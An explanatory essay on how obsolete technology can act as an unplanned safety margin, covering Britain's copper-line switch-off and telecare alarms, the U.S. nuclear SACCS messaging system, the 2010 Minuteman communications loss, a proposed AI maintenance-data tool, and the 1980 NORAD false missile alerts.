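# Obsolete technology as an accidental safety margin, and what modernization removes

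## What an accidental safety margin is

An accidental safety margin is a property of a system that limits damage although nobody designed or maintained it for that purpose. A machine may work too slowly to do much harm before someone notices a fault, or it may have no connection through which an attacker could reach it. Replacing the machine usually removes the protection, and because no specification lists it, the planners may not know they are removing it. Britain's copper telephone network, which is now closing, is an everyday example.

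### The telephone that worked in a blackout

A copper telephone line carries electricity from the local exchange as well as speech, so a corded telephone keeps working when the house loses power. Ofcom's *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018), guidance from the British communications regulator, describes this and explains that it is ending because the old network is running out of spare parts and engineers who know how to repair it. The old network is therefore a legacy system, meaning old hardware or software still in use after its suppliers, spare parts or trained staff have become scarce.

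Calls over the internet need a router, and the router needs mains power. A full-fibre line cannot supply that power because glass fibre carries light, not electric current. Ofcom noted in 2011 that if the power fails and the customer has no alternative supply, the telephone stops working, including for emergency calls.

BT, the former state monopoly, announced in 2017 that it would retire its analogue network by the end of 2025, but its network arm, Openreach, now has until 31 January 2027. Two other operators, Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, will finish later that year. By the end of November 2026, the industry had moved more than 96% of 35.2 million landlines off analogue, according to a ministerial letter reproduced in full in Jackson (2026), *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely*.

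Problems arose with telecare, the personal alarms that let elderly or disabled people reach a monitoring centre, often by pressing a pendant. The consumer group Which? puts the number of UK households using a personal alarm at about 1.8 million. Drawing on documents obtained by the Financial Times, Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover* reports that two Virgin Media O2 customers died in 2023, one in June and one in November, within days of their alarms failing after their analogue lines were switched off. Nobody has formally linked either death to the failed alarm. The company said it had no reason to believe that disconnection played a role, and both customers had underlying health conditions.

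Ministers called in the providers on 14 December 2023. Within days the industry agreed to pause forced moves, but only those that put a customer's telecare at any risk, according to a BT statement in The Independent's *Telecoms firms agree digital landline migration pause amid safety alarm concerns*. The providers also signed a charter, summarised in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New measures to better protect vulnerable customers agreed with Telecoms firms*. Under it, the providers will not move a telecare user to a digital line until the provider, the customer or the alarm company has confirmed that a compatible alarm is in place and working.

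Ofcom (2025) fined Virgin Media £23.8 million because the company had failed to record properly which customers had alarms and, despite knowing the risks, had disconnected alarm users who did not engage with the switch. The alarms could not reach anyone while they were disconnected, and thousands of people were at direct risk over some sixteen months. Ofcom also investigated whether the company had kept emergency calls available without interruption, but made no finding, citing administrative priorities (*Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers*, 2023). Since the findings against the company do not concern blackouts, the best-documented harm in this case came from a badly run changeover, not from losing the safety margin that line power provided.

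In February 2026 Ofcom also raised concerns about BT, whose staff could get wrong whether a customer used telecare and whose repairs for such customers could be slow or inconsistent. BT has since agreed to extra checks (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users during digital phone*). Providers can again force customers to move, on conditions they set out in *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026). They must try to find alarm users by sharing data with local councils and checking which lines have dialled monitoring centres. They start with a small group of customers who are unlikely to come to harm, and they may have to reconnect the old line temporarily if the new one leaves someone without service.

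### What the battery covers

A battery now replaces line power. Providers have a binding duty to take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to the emergency services, but how they should do this in a power cut is set out only in non-binding guidance. Ofcom expects each provider to offer at least one solution that allows emergency calls for at least an hour, free to customers who are at risk because they depend on their landline. Under its broader 2011 guidance, every customer whose telephone service ran over fibre to the home was to have a battery.

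Ofcom chose a minimum of one hour because most domestic power cuts are shorter than that, and it had weighed the costs of longer protection against the benefits, according to its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2023). This is sensible for the typical cut but less so for the person the margin exists to protect, because the battery starts to drain when the power fails and may be flat by the time that person needs to call for help. Ofcom expects providers to consider longer protection for customers who regularly have longer cuts. Consumer Scotland's *Power cuts and lost connections* argues for raising the minimum because some consumers may face cuts of several hours or even days. Under the *Public Switched Telephone Network charter*, providers have promised to work towards more than an hour, but only "where battery back-up solutions are provided", so the older guidance still governs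 who gets one.

A battery in the hall also does not power equipment further up the line. Verizon, an American telecoms company, told Ofcom's 2018 consultation that a wide power cut can also take out the street cabinet or the exchange. Mobile phones have the same weakness. ISPreview reported Ofcom modelling in which around two thirds of the population could make an emergency call during a cut of up to about an hour. Roughly 20% of mast sites have backup power for that long, and only 5% have it for six hours. In June 2026 Ofcom clarified what it expects mobile operators to do about power cuts, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

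### Accidental and designed margins

A designed safety margin is a limit that someone set deliberately to contain failure and that an owner tests and maintains. The backup battery comes close to this because it has a stated running time, a company must supply it, and a regulator can act if the company does not.

Line power was only partly an accidental safety margin. Telephone companies gave their exchanges batteries and generators on purpose, to keep the network running. But they put current on the line to make the telephone work, and the benefit to households during a power cut was a by-product. No one had the job of preserving it inside the home, and by 2018 it had largely gone. Ofcom cited research in which 68% of customers with a home landline had only cordless phones, whose base units need mains power and tend not to have a battery. Even in homes whose only phone was a landline, half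 of customers used a cordless one. By buying more convenient handsets, people had given up the protection, mostly without knowing it, years before the network was due to close.

However, a safety margin that has an owner is not necessarily larger than an accidental one. Line power lasted as long as the telephone exchange did, while the minimum for its replacement is an hour.

Four kinds of accidental margin recur in nuclear command, industrial control and finance: delay, isolation, manual steps and old hardware. Delay limits what a faulty system can do in an hour, whatever the fault. Isolation keeps a failure or an intruder from crossing between systems. Its strictest form is the air gap, in which a system has no connection to outside networks. Manual steps require a person to handle each order or transaction, and that person may notice that it looks wrong. They also keep staff in practice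 for manual fallback, the ability to keep a process running, or restart it, by hand when its automation fails. Old hardware may protect a system because few people know how to attack it, because common malicious software doesn't run on it, or because, like the corded telephone, it doesn't depend on something that its successor needs.

Each of these also does harm. Delay slows the response to a failure as well as the failure itself, and isolation keeps out security updates as well as intruders. People make mistakes when they do repetitive work by hand, and old machines break. Engineers therefore usually have good reasons to replace these systems.

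AI-enabled modernization means replacing or connecting old systems so that AI can run on them, or using AI to do the replacing. The telephone case doesn't depend on AI, but the same mechanism applies to AI-enabled modernization, which may well remove several margins at once. Software that acts on a plant's sensor readings needs a data connection, hardware recent enough to support it, and permission to act without waiting for a clerk.

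### Loss and time

Two rough formulas make the trade-off easier to see.

Loss ≈ loss rate × time the failure runs

Time margin = time to irreversible harm − response time

The loss rate is the damage a failure does per unit of time. Response time is the time needed to detect the failure, decide what to do and stop it. A failure that does not end by itself runs for that long. The first formula assumes a steady loss rate. If a failure spreads from part to part, the rate rises, so using the starting rate understates the loss.

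At a hypothetical mail-order pharmacy, staff pack 20 parcels an hour by hand. One morning, a faulty template starts putting the wrong dose on every label. A pharmacist checking the day's work finds the error six hours later, after staff have packed 120 mislabeled parcels. The van leaves ten hours after the fault began, so every parcel is still in the building and the time margin is four hours.

The pharmacy then installs a robot that packs 600 parcels an hour, thirty times as many as before, and each parcel goes to a courier ten minutes after packing. Software monitors the labels. The result of a labeling error now depends on how quickly that software, or a person, stops the line.

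| Arrangement | Response time | Wrong parcels | Time margin | Wrong parcels already gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6 hours | 120 | 4 hours | 0 |
| Robot, fast response | 5 minutes | 50 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Robot, slower response | 11 minutes | 110 | −1 minute | 10 |
| Robot, slow response | 20 minutes | 200 | −10 minutes | 100 |

With a five-minute response, the new system is better: it produces fewer than half as many wrong parcels, and none are delivered. The break-even point for the number of errors is twelve minutes, a thirtieth of the old six hours. In the eleven-minute row, the robot has still made fewer mistakes than the staff did, but ten patients have the wrong medicine, up from none. A modernization can therefore reduce the loss while worsening the time margin. Which matters more depends on whether anyone can undo the harm.

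The monitoring software could also read the same faulty template as the robot and miss the error, which would again go unnoticed for six hours until the pharmacist caught it. By then the pharmacy would have packed 3,600 wrong parcels and sent out 3,500 of them. Whether the new arrangement is safer overall depends on how often this happens, and a record of quick responses to ordinary faults is little help in estimating that.

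### Perrow on coupling and slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account of why time matters so much in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow placed systems on two scales, the complexity of their interactions and the tightness of their coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not expect and may be unable to see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, such as a chemical plant, one part's failure reaches other parts before anyone can intervene. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and it has little slack, meaning spare time, stock, equipment or staff. In a university, which is loosely coupled, a department can postpone a lecture or find another lecturer with little effect on anything else.

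Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common.

In his comparison, people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise a buffer or a substitute from whatever is at hand, but the designers of a tightly coupled system have to provide it in advance because there will be no time to improvise. The hours that the pharmacy's parcels spent waiting for the van worked as an improvised buffer, although nobody had scheduled the van as a safety measure. Once the couriers came every few minutes, the pharmacy needed a designed limit, perhaps a rule that holds each batch until someone has checked a sample.

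Perrow thought that added safety devices could themselves contribute to accidents, because they give a system more parts and more ways for those parts to interact. He placed industries on his two scales by judgement and offered no measure of coupling, so an engineer can learn from his scheme that slack matters, but not how much is enough.

### Judging a claimed case

Four questions are worth asking about any claim that old technology prevented a disaster: What limited the damage? Did anyone design that limit? What would have happened without it? What replaced it?

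For the copper line, most of the answers are fairly clear. Power from the exchange kept corded phones working, the benefit in the home was largely unplanned, and customers who depend on their landline now have a backup battery that lasts at least an hour. The third question is much harder. Ofcom estimated in 2018 that about 2 million adults lived in a home with a landline and no mobile phone. That gives a rough idea of how many people stood to lose something, but not of how many had a corded phone, needed help during a power cut and got it because the line was live.

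That difficulty is general, and selection bias makes it worse. Old equipment sometimes saves the day, but in many more cases it does not, and those cases are rarely reported. A newspaper may run a feature on an antique machine that survives a crisis, but it is unlikely to cover a worn-out one that breaks on an ordinary afternoon and needs repair. To learn whether age protects a system, one would have to count both the failures and the survivals among old systems, and compare them with those of newer systems under similar strain.

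Copper phone lines can be both a safety margin and a source of risk. Ofcom describes the network as beyond its intended lifespan and increasingly unreliable, and the government accepts that alarm users who stay on it face a growing risk as outages increase. When a copper line fails, an alarm that depends on it can't call for help, whether or not there is a power cut. Telephone companies have an interest in stressing these faults because they want to retire the network, but Ofcom, which has no lines to retire, takes the same view.

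The best evidence would come from two similar systems exposed to the same fault or attack, one with the limit and one without, but such pairs are rare. When none is available, a technical record that identifies the step at which the damage stopped is much stronger evidence than an official's later remark that the old equipment was a blessing.

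## The nuclear message system that ran on floppy disks

The best-known official praise for old equipment is about the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), a message network that the U.S. Air Force runs from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. SACCS used 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019. That October, the officer in charge of it, Lt. Col. Jason Rossi, told a reporter that "it's the age that provides that security". He was probably right that SACCS is hard to attack remotely, but it is much less clear that age is the reason. The Air Force gave Congress a different view of the system's security the same year.

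### What SACCS carries

SACCS belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. It transmits emergency action messages, the coded orders that would direct crews to use nuclear weapons, along with other instructions to the forces and reports on their status. The U.S. Air Force budget document *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019) lists bombers, tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and land-based missiles among the forces SACCS serves.

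The Air Force classes SACCS as "non-survivable", meaning it can't be counted on to keep working through a nuclear attack. *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernization (Hays, 2026), describes how the same orders can travel by radio, satellite and command aircraft. So losing SACCS alone would not cut the president off from the weapons.

The system's age depends on which part one counts. The Air Force first fielded it in 1963 and updated it in 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the research group that also published Hays's study. Its computer, the IBM Series/1, came out in 1976 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016). The Defense Department put the system's age at 53 years when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked about old computers in 2016. GAO's *Information Technology* cautioned that individual parts might be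 newer.

The disks became famous in 2014, when a 23-year-old missile officer told a television crew that she had never seen one before starting the job. After GAO highlighted them again two years later, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the system remained in use because "in short, it still works". She promised new storage by the end of 2017, according to GPS Daily's *US nuke force still using floppy disks*. The Air Force finished moving to solid-state storage about eighteen months late, and much of the other hardware was still decades old.

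### Whether age provides the security

Rossi gave his reason in the same interview: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* quotes the remark and also reports the end of the floppy disks. The disks had been gone for four months by then, so Rossi can't have been relying on them.

He had some support. Maj. Gen. Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missiles, said in CBS News' *Who's minding the nukes?* (2014) that the older systems provided "huge safety" against some cyber threats. Weinstein cited an internal analysis of the whole network, after which the engineers had recommended leaving it alone for the time being. An analysis is better evidence than a hunch, but he described it in only a sentence or two. He attributed the safety to the way the system had been developed and its separation from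 the internet, and a new system could have both.

"Age" could refer here to at least three protections, which stop different attackers: SACCS has no internet address, its disks and parts are rare, and few people know how it works.

Machines on the internet, and on private networks built the same way, use numbers called IP addresses to find one another. A machine without one does not show up when attackers scan the internet for targets, and outsiders cannot send it anything directly over the internet. This protects it against the easiest and most common attacks, but it does not isolate the machine as fully as an air gap would. An older description from the Federation of American Scientists lists six outside systems that exchanged data with SACCS, including a weather center, a military message network and a satellite link. Those links may have changed since, but an intruder in one of those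 systems would have had a starting point for an attack on SACCS.

The lack of a network address also doesn't stop someone who can touch the equipment or supply its parts. The malicious program Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. A later section covers how intruders have reached disconnected industrial systems.

The scarcity of disks and parts would hinder a careless or casual insider, since ordinary malware does not run on a Series/1 and hardly anyone owns an 8-inch drive, but a foreign intelligence service could buy one. The Air Force's spare parts often came from eBay, according to The Record's *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable?*. If so, scarcity may have made it easier to tamper with spare parts, because a buyer who depends on second-hand sellers has trouble knowing who handled a circuit board before it arrived.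 Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, have argued that the United States could vouch for the origin of its chips much better during the Cold War than it can now (Government Executive's *As America's Nukes and Sensors Get More Connected*), but a part made in the 1970s keeps that advantage only if it has stayed in trusted hands.

Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher who has written a book on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, makes the case that scarce knowledge protects these systems. He told The Record in 2022 that very few people know how to get at many of them, and that the prevailing assessment was that nuclear command and control is "mostly robust" against cyberattack. Obscurity works less well against a government that wants this particular target and can spend years on it than against attackers who can choose an easier one, particularly because IBM sold the Series/1 commercially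 and people outside the military learned to program it.

Lin argues more broadly that people always want computers to do more, so designers add components, which makes it more likely that one of them has a flaw nobody considered. That seems right, but it favors simple systems of any age, so a new system that did as little as SACCS would share the benefit.

Air Force programmers at Offutt also update SACCS software constantly, mostly the parts that missile crews and other users see, and rewrite old code to make it easier to maintain, Insinna reported. Any new version could contain a mistake or sabotage by a disloyal programmer. Long before Rossi spoke, the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Automated Command Control System-Data Transmission Subsystem (SACCS-DTS) Software Configuration Management* (1997) set out procedures for controlling changes. A year later, the Air Force made compliance with a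 network security plan (1998) a condition of the network's accreditation. These safety margins are deliberate, and an office is responsible for each.

Other designed safeguards help prevent a breach of SACCS from leading to a launch. Emergency action messages carry authentication codes. Missile crews told CBS News that they also need enabling codes they do not hold, and that one launch control center cannot launch alone. An intruder on the network would therefore find it much easier to block or delay a message than to forge a convincing order. Blocking a message could still be very serious in a crisis, and the duplicate routes protect against this danger more than any other.

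The Air Force's budget requests are also hard to reconcile with Rossi's claim. *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (U.S. Air Force, 2015), the first request for money to replace SACCS, listed reliability, cost, scarce parts and a better user interface among its reasons, but not cybersecurity. By February 2019, the Air Force was also saying that new equipment "mitigates cybersecurity issues" and that the replacement would keep the system secure against modern threats. Budget requests are partly written to persuade, so this does not prove that SACCS was insecure. But Rossi was talking to a reporter about a system he was in charge of, so he was unlikely to call it vulnerable.

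There is no public evidence that SACCS's age ever stopped an attack. The Air Force would probably keep such an attack secret, so we can conclude little from the lack of evidence. Most plausibly, a dedicated network and strict controls provided most of the protection, and the system's age helped keep out less determined attackers.

### What age cost

GAO's 2016 criticism covered the whole federal government, which spent more than 75% of its fiscal 2015 IT budget on operating and maintaining existing systems. Of about 7,000 IT investments, 5,233 went entirely to operations and maintenance. Annual spending on development and modernization fell by $7.3 billion between fiscal 2010 and 2017. Two Treasury tax systems were worse cases than SACCS. They were about three years older and had no firm replacement date, whereas the Defense Department had a plan with dates for upgrading parts of SACCS.

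GAO found that replacement parts for SACCS were hard to get because they were obsolete. It also warned that agencies with legacy systems may have to pay a premium for people who understand them, as FOX 5 New York's *GAO* reported.

Insinna reported that technicians on a modern system replace a broken circuit board, while SACCS technicians repair the board itself, which can mean hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire. The Air Force hired civilians for this because airmen would have needed years of training. Some of those civilians had more than a decade of experience, and Rossi said some of his people could diagnose a fault from its code alone. Airmen, many of whom had trained on modern networks, still had to find the faulty components.

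This same scarcity of knowledge supposedly protects the system, but it hurts the Air Force more than it hinders an attacker. The Air Force needs several experts every week for as long as SACCS runs, while an attacker might need only one for a single operation.

Repair also has a limit. In 2015 the Air Force told Congress that some SACCS equipment was "no longer repairable" and that the system might stop working once the spares ran out. It repeated the warning almost word for word in 2019. Meanwhile, the replacement fell behind schedule. The 2015 schedule had its second phase finishing in 2020, and the 2019 schedule put full operation in late fiscal 2023. The budget released in March 2024 still forecast development spending on the wider program through 2029, according to HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the Air Force's request.

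### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with a full squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The fault was in the equipment that connects underground launch control centers to their missiles, not in SACCS, but the incident shows that old equipment with no internet connection can fail without an enemy attack.

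Air & Space Forces Magazine published the fullest technical account, from Air Force spokesman Lt. Col. John Thomas. A squadron has five control centers, each normally responsible for ten missiles. The centers send electronic queries to the missiles to check their condition. That morning the queries fell out of sync and jammed the line, as if 50 people were speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Crews had to identify and isolate the equipment causing the jam, and they moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center. Four centers were soon back on the network, and technicians kept the fifth offline for study.

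Early reports blamed a power failure, as Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) recounted. Thomas denied that the power had failed or that there had been any danger of an unauthorized launch. He saw no evidence of tampering and said the Air Force never lost the ability to launch. Lt. Gen. Frank Klotz, the head of Global Strike Command, traced the trouble to an equipment malfunction in one control center.

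The squadron was tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, and a fault in one center spread to the other four. A designed safety margin contained it, because one center could take over the whole squadron. Weinstein later called the episode serious but not dangerous. John Noonan, a former missile officer, was more concerned. He had lost contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times in 300 shifts, and told a panel that losing 50 to one bad circuit board was "a very serious reliability issue" (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

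It is uncertain whether age caused the failure. Thomas told reporters that the problem could be the part, how it was installed or how the system had queried it (Taipei Times, 2010). Air Force experts also thought the failure resembled faults at two other missile bases in the late 1990s, which might suggest a design weakness as much as wear. Keeping the system off the internet did not protect it from any of these problems.

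### Networked successors

The SACCS replacement will give up the property that Rossi praised. HigherGov describes a move from time-division multiplexing to Internet Protocol. Time-division multiplexing gives each connection a fixed, recurring slot on a shared line, so a machine can communicate only with whatever is at the other end of its slots. With Internet Protocol, machines send packets to addresses, and any machine on the network can try to reach any other unless something blocks it.

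A private network can use the same protocol, so this does not mean putting nuclear orders on the public internet. But defenders now have to provide some of the protection that the fixed slots used to provide, and the Air Force plans dedicated cybersecurity teams to do it. In Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, an Air Force article, Rossi called it "dangerous to assume" that his unit could run commercial-based systems the way it ran the old ones. This warning is more useful than his remark about age because here he identifies a protection that would disappear and says that people must replace it.

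Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, expected the weapons that replace Minuteman and other nuclear systems to be "network connected", unlike their predecessors. The board, a panel of outside experts, therefore spent 2017 studying surety, the assurance that a nuclear weapon will work when the president orders it and that nobody can hijack it or set it off by accident. Dahm asked in Government Executive's *Hacking Into Future Nuclear Weapons* how far the existing certification process would apply to networked weapons. The Air Force was out of practice because it had last certified a new nuclear system, the B-2 bomber, in the early 1990s.

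Dahm's successor, James Chow, presented the results that September. The new systems relied increasingly on digital components, and adversaries had become better at attacking those components and their supply chains. Chow also doubted that the Air Force had the resources to certify so many new systems at once. Asked whether more links between weapons made certification harder, he said only that it was "more complicated" and pointed to new tools for resilience, a system's ability to keep working under attack. The board wanted ways to measure that ability.

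Connections also have benefits. Sensors that share data can give leaders more time to decide and help prevent false alarms like those the next section describes.

Hays, a former space-policy adviser at the Pentagon, makes the most careful case for old technology. He accepts that legacy and analog designs reduce exposure to some modern cyberattacks, but he thinks the growing risk comes from connecting older systems to newer digital components. He names malware, spoofing (passing off false data as genuine) and attacks that overwhelm a system with traffic.

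The connection between an old system and a new one can be weak even if neither has a fault of its own. For example, an old message processor might accept whatever arrives on its dedicated line because, when engineers built it, only a trusted machine could be at the other end. If someone then fits an adapter that translates messages from a new network, the processor will still accept everything on that line, but the messages can now come from any machine that can reach the adapter. Unless the adapter checks what it passes on, the old equipment loses its isolation and still lacks the defenses a modern system would have. Hays is arguing about how such systems fit together, and he does not cite a known breach of American NC3 at such a connection.

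The old and new equipment will have to work together for a long time. The Air Force's 2019 plan for replacing SACCS included software for an adapter, and a later budget describes the new system as a bridge to Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman (HigherGov). Sentinel is years late, and in May 2026 the Air Force asked companies how to keep Minuteman's guidance system running through 2050, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026).

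### One AI interface for sixty systems

To help keep the old missile going, the Air Force asked companies on 24 July 2026 about an AI agent that could gather data on Minuteman III from about 60 disconnected systems, ranging from shared networks to local hard drives. Staff now compile much of this data by hand, for instance to judge when a part will need replacing. The agent would present design drawings, maintenance data and other records through one interface, in close to real time. Earlier attempts to bring the data together failed, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026).

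The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is market research and carries no contract or funding. It gives AI no part in launching or operating the missiles. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified data, and the Air Force might later add information classified as secret.

Maintenance records are separate from launch controls, so someone who broke into the proposed interface would not gain launch codes or a way to send orders to a missile. But they might learn which parts were failing and how quickly spares were running out. At present an intruder would have to break into many systems to learn all this, so the scattered records are probably an accidental safety margin for secrecy, though an expensive one.

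Errors could also spread further. A clerk who misreads one base's records may affect only that base, but an AI agent that misjudged the life of a component could repeat the mistake across all 400 missiles. Airmen who had stopped compiling the figures themselves would be less likely to notice. Such errors could leave some missiles unable to launch when ordered, though they could not cause a launch.

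However, scattered records make it hard to see a pattern. The 2010 failure in Wyoming resembled faults at bases in Montana and North Dakota more than a decade earlier, and a searchable record of all three might help engineers catch a recurring defect. The Air Force could get most of this benefit from a tool that reads copies of the records and cannot alter the originals, as long as technicians still inspect a sample of the parts it marks as sound.

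## The false missile warnings of June 1980

SACCS carries orders to the nuclear forces, while other parts of NC3 provide warning of an attack. A fault in the warning systems can be worse than a lost message because it might persuade leaders to give an order they would otherwise never consider. On 3 June 1980, a failing chip caused American screens to show thousands of Soviet missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. The alert ended after 33 minutes. Luck helped, but most of the protection came from deliberately giving officers access to sensor data that had not passed through the faulty device.

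### How a line test turned into an attack

NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian air defense command, ran the warning system from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent warning data to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that center's backup in Maryland.

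Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the alarms, describe how the data moved in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four posts. Other radars, including those for detecting intercontinental missiles coming over the Arctic, reported only to NORAD, which analyzed all the data and sent its results to the other three posts. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon therefore received some data directly from the sensors and, separately, NORAD's summary.

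NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A small communications computer assembled this message after the main computer had finished its analysis. When a chip in the small computer failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a test message of 000 could arrive as 002 or 200.

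Error checks should have caught this. A simple check is an extra value calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates to see whether the message has changed. But according to the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), the computers removed these checks and added them again as messages passed between parts of the system. If a message was altered after its check was removed, it could be given a new check that matched the altered version.

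NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing wrong, so the crew in Cheyenne Mountain could not see what they were sending.

### Thirty-three minutes

The chip had shown signs of failing on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate center's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began looking for the cause.

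No single document gives the whole sequence for 3 June, so the timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's report, a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), and a NORAD talking paper (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980). Times are Eastern and approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
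| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
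| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

During the display conference, the Pentagon's screen also showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The president's emergency command plane taxied into position near Washington but did not take off.

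There were three levels of conference. The lowest, a missile display conference, brought the duty officers together by telephone. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences at this level and 78 more about possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Hart and Goldwater count only four in 1979 and the first half of 1980. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but no one had ever convened one.

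The accounts disagree in several places. Hart and Goldwater put the start at about 2:26 and report that SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as the missiles appeared, a call the other two documents leave out. They also say the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Brown's memo says the duty officer upgraded the conference and then asked NORAD for an assessment, although NORAD had already judged the data false at about 2:40. A State Department memo, Bartholomew (1980), *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, says each June alarm lasted about three minutes. That may be roughly how long officers took to recognize the error, but it is not how long the alert lasted.

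The explanation for the fault is also incomplete, because random 2s can produce counts of 200 or 2,020 missiles but not the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Investigators traced the failure to one chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins, but in August Brown told Carter that they still did not know what had physically gone wrong inside it.

### The call to Brzezinski

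The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, then on the White House staff. He wrote that William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

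The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints this account and dates the call to 9 November 1979, the day of an earlier false alarm. Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

June seems the best fit. The hour matches, the 2,200 missiles are close to the 2,020 on SAC's screen, and Odom listened to that night's conference call, which he described as "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. But when Brzezinski reported to Carter soon afterwards in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), he did not mention receiving a call. The account may also merge memories of two nights. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call about a single missile that a radar had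 supposedly detected off Oregon, as he told Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979).

If the call did come on 3 June, Odom probably made it after 2:49, when the more senior conference began. Brzezinski would then have been preparing to wake the president after the command posts had already concluded that the warning data were false.

### What contained the error

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers decided within minutes that the attack was not real: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and officers at different command posts were seeing different things.

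Of the three clues, only the sensor check was designed, and the other two came from the particular way the chip failed. Hart and Goldwater describe the long-standing use of two kinds of sensor, one for heat and one for radar, as a "fundamental and critical design feature." A chip that failed more consistently, adding the same 20 missiles to every screen, would have produced a more believable picture. The randomness of the fault was an accidental safety margin that nobody could have counted on.

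In the alarm of 9 November 1979, the error entered at a different point. A simulated attack meant for testing got into the live system, so NORAD's own display was wrong as well and showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon still noticed contradictions within a minute because they could see data directly from the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a memo in which Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Brown was defending his own department's system, but the direct feed exposed quite different faults in 1979 and 1980, which is fairly good evidence that it mattered.

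NORAD's unaffected screen helped the crew in Colorado say confidently that there was no attack, but it also hid the bad messages from the people best able to recognize them. Brown listed this separation among the three main causes of the alarms, along with the failed circuit and the weak error checks. He thought that fixing any one of the three beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner.

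Telephone calls were partly a designed check, since the conferences followed a set procedure. But the permanent voice link, "Voice Tell", came only afterwards. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated describes it as a secure line that stayed open between the command posts so that officers could overrule a false display at once.

SAC's first steps were also designed to be reversible. Starting a bomber's engines does not launch it, and senior leaders would have had to give many more orders before an attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter there was no chance that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irreversible action.

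According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have launched bombers if the same alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, worried about plans adopted in the late 1970s for launching missiles while an attack was still under way, which left less time to confirm that the attack was real.

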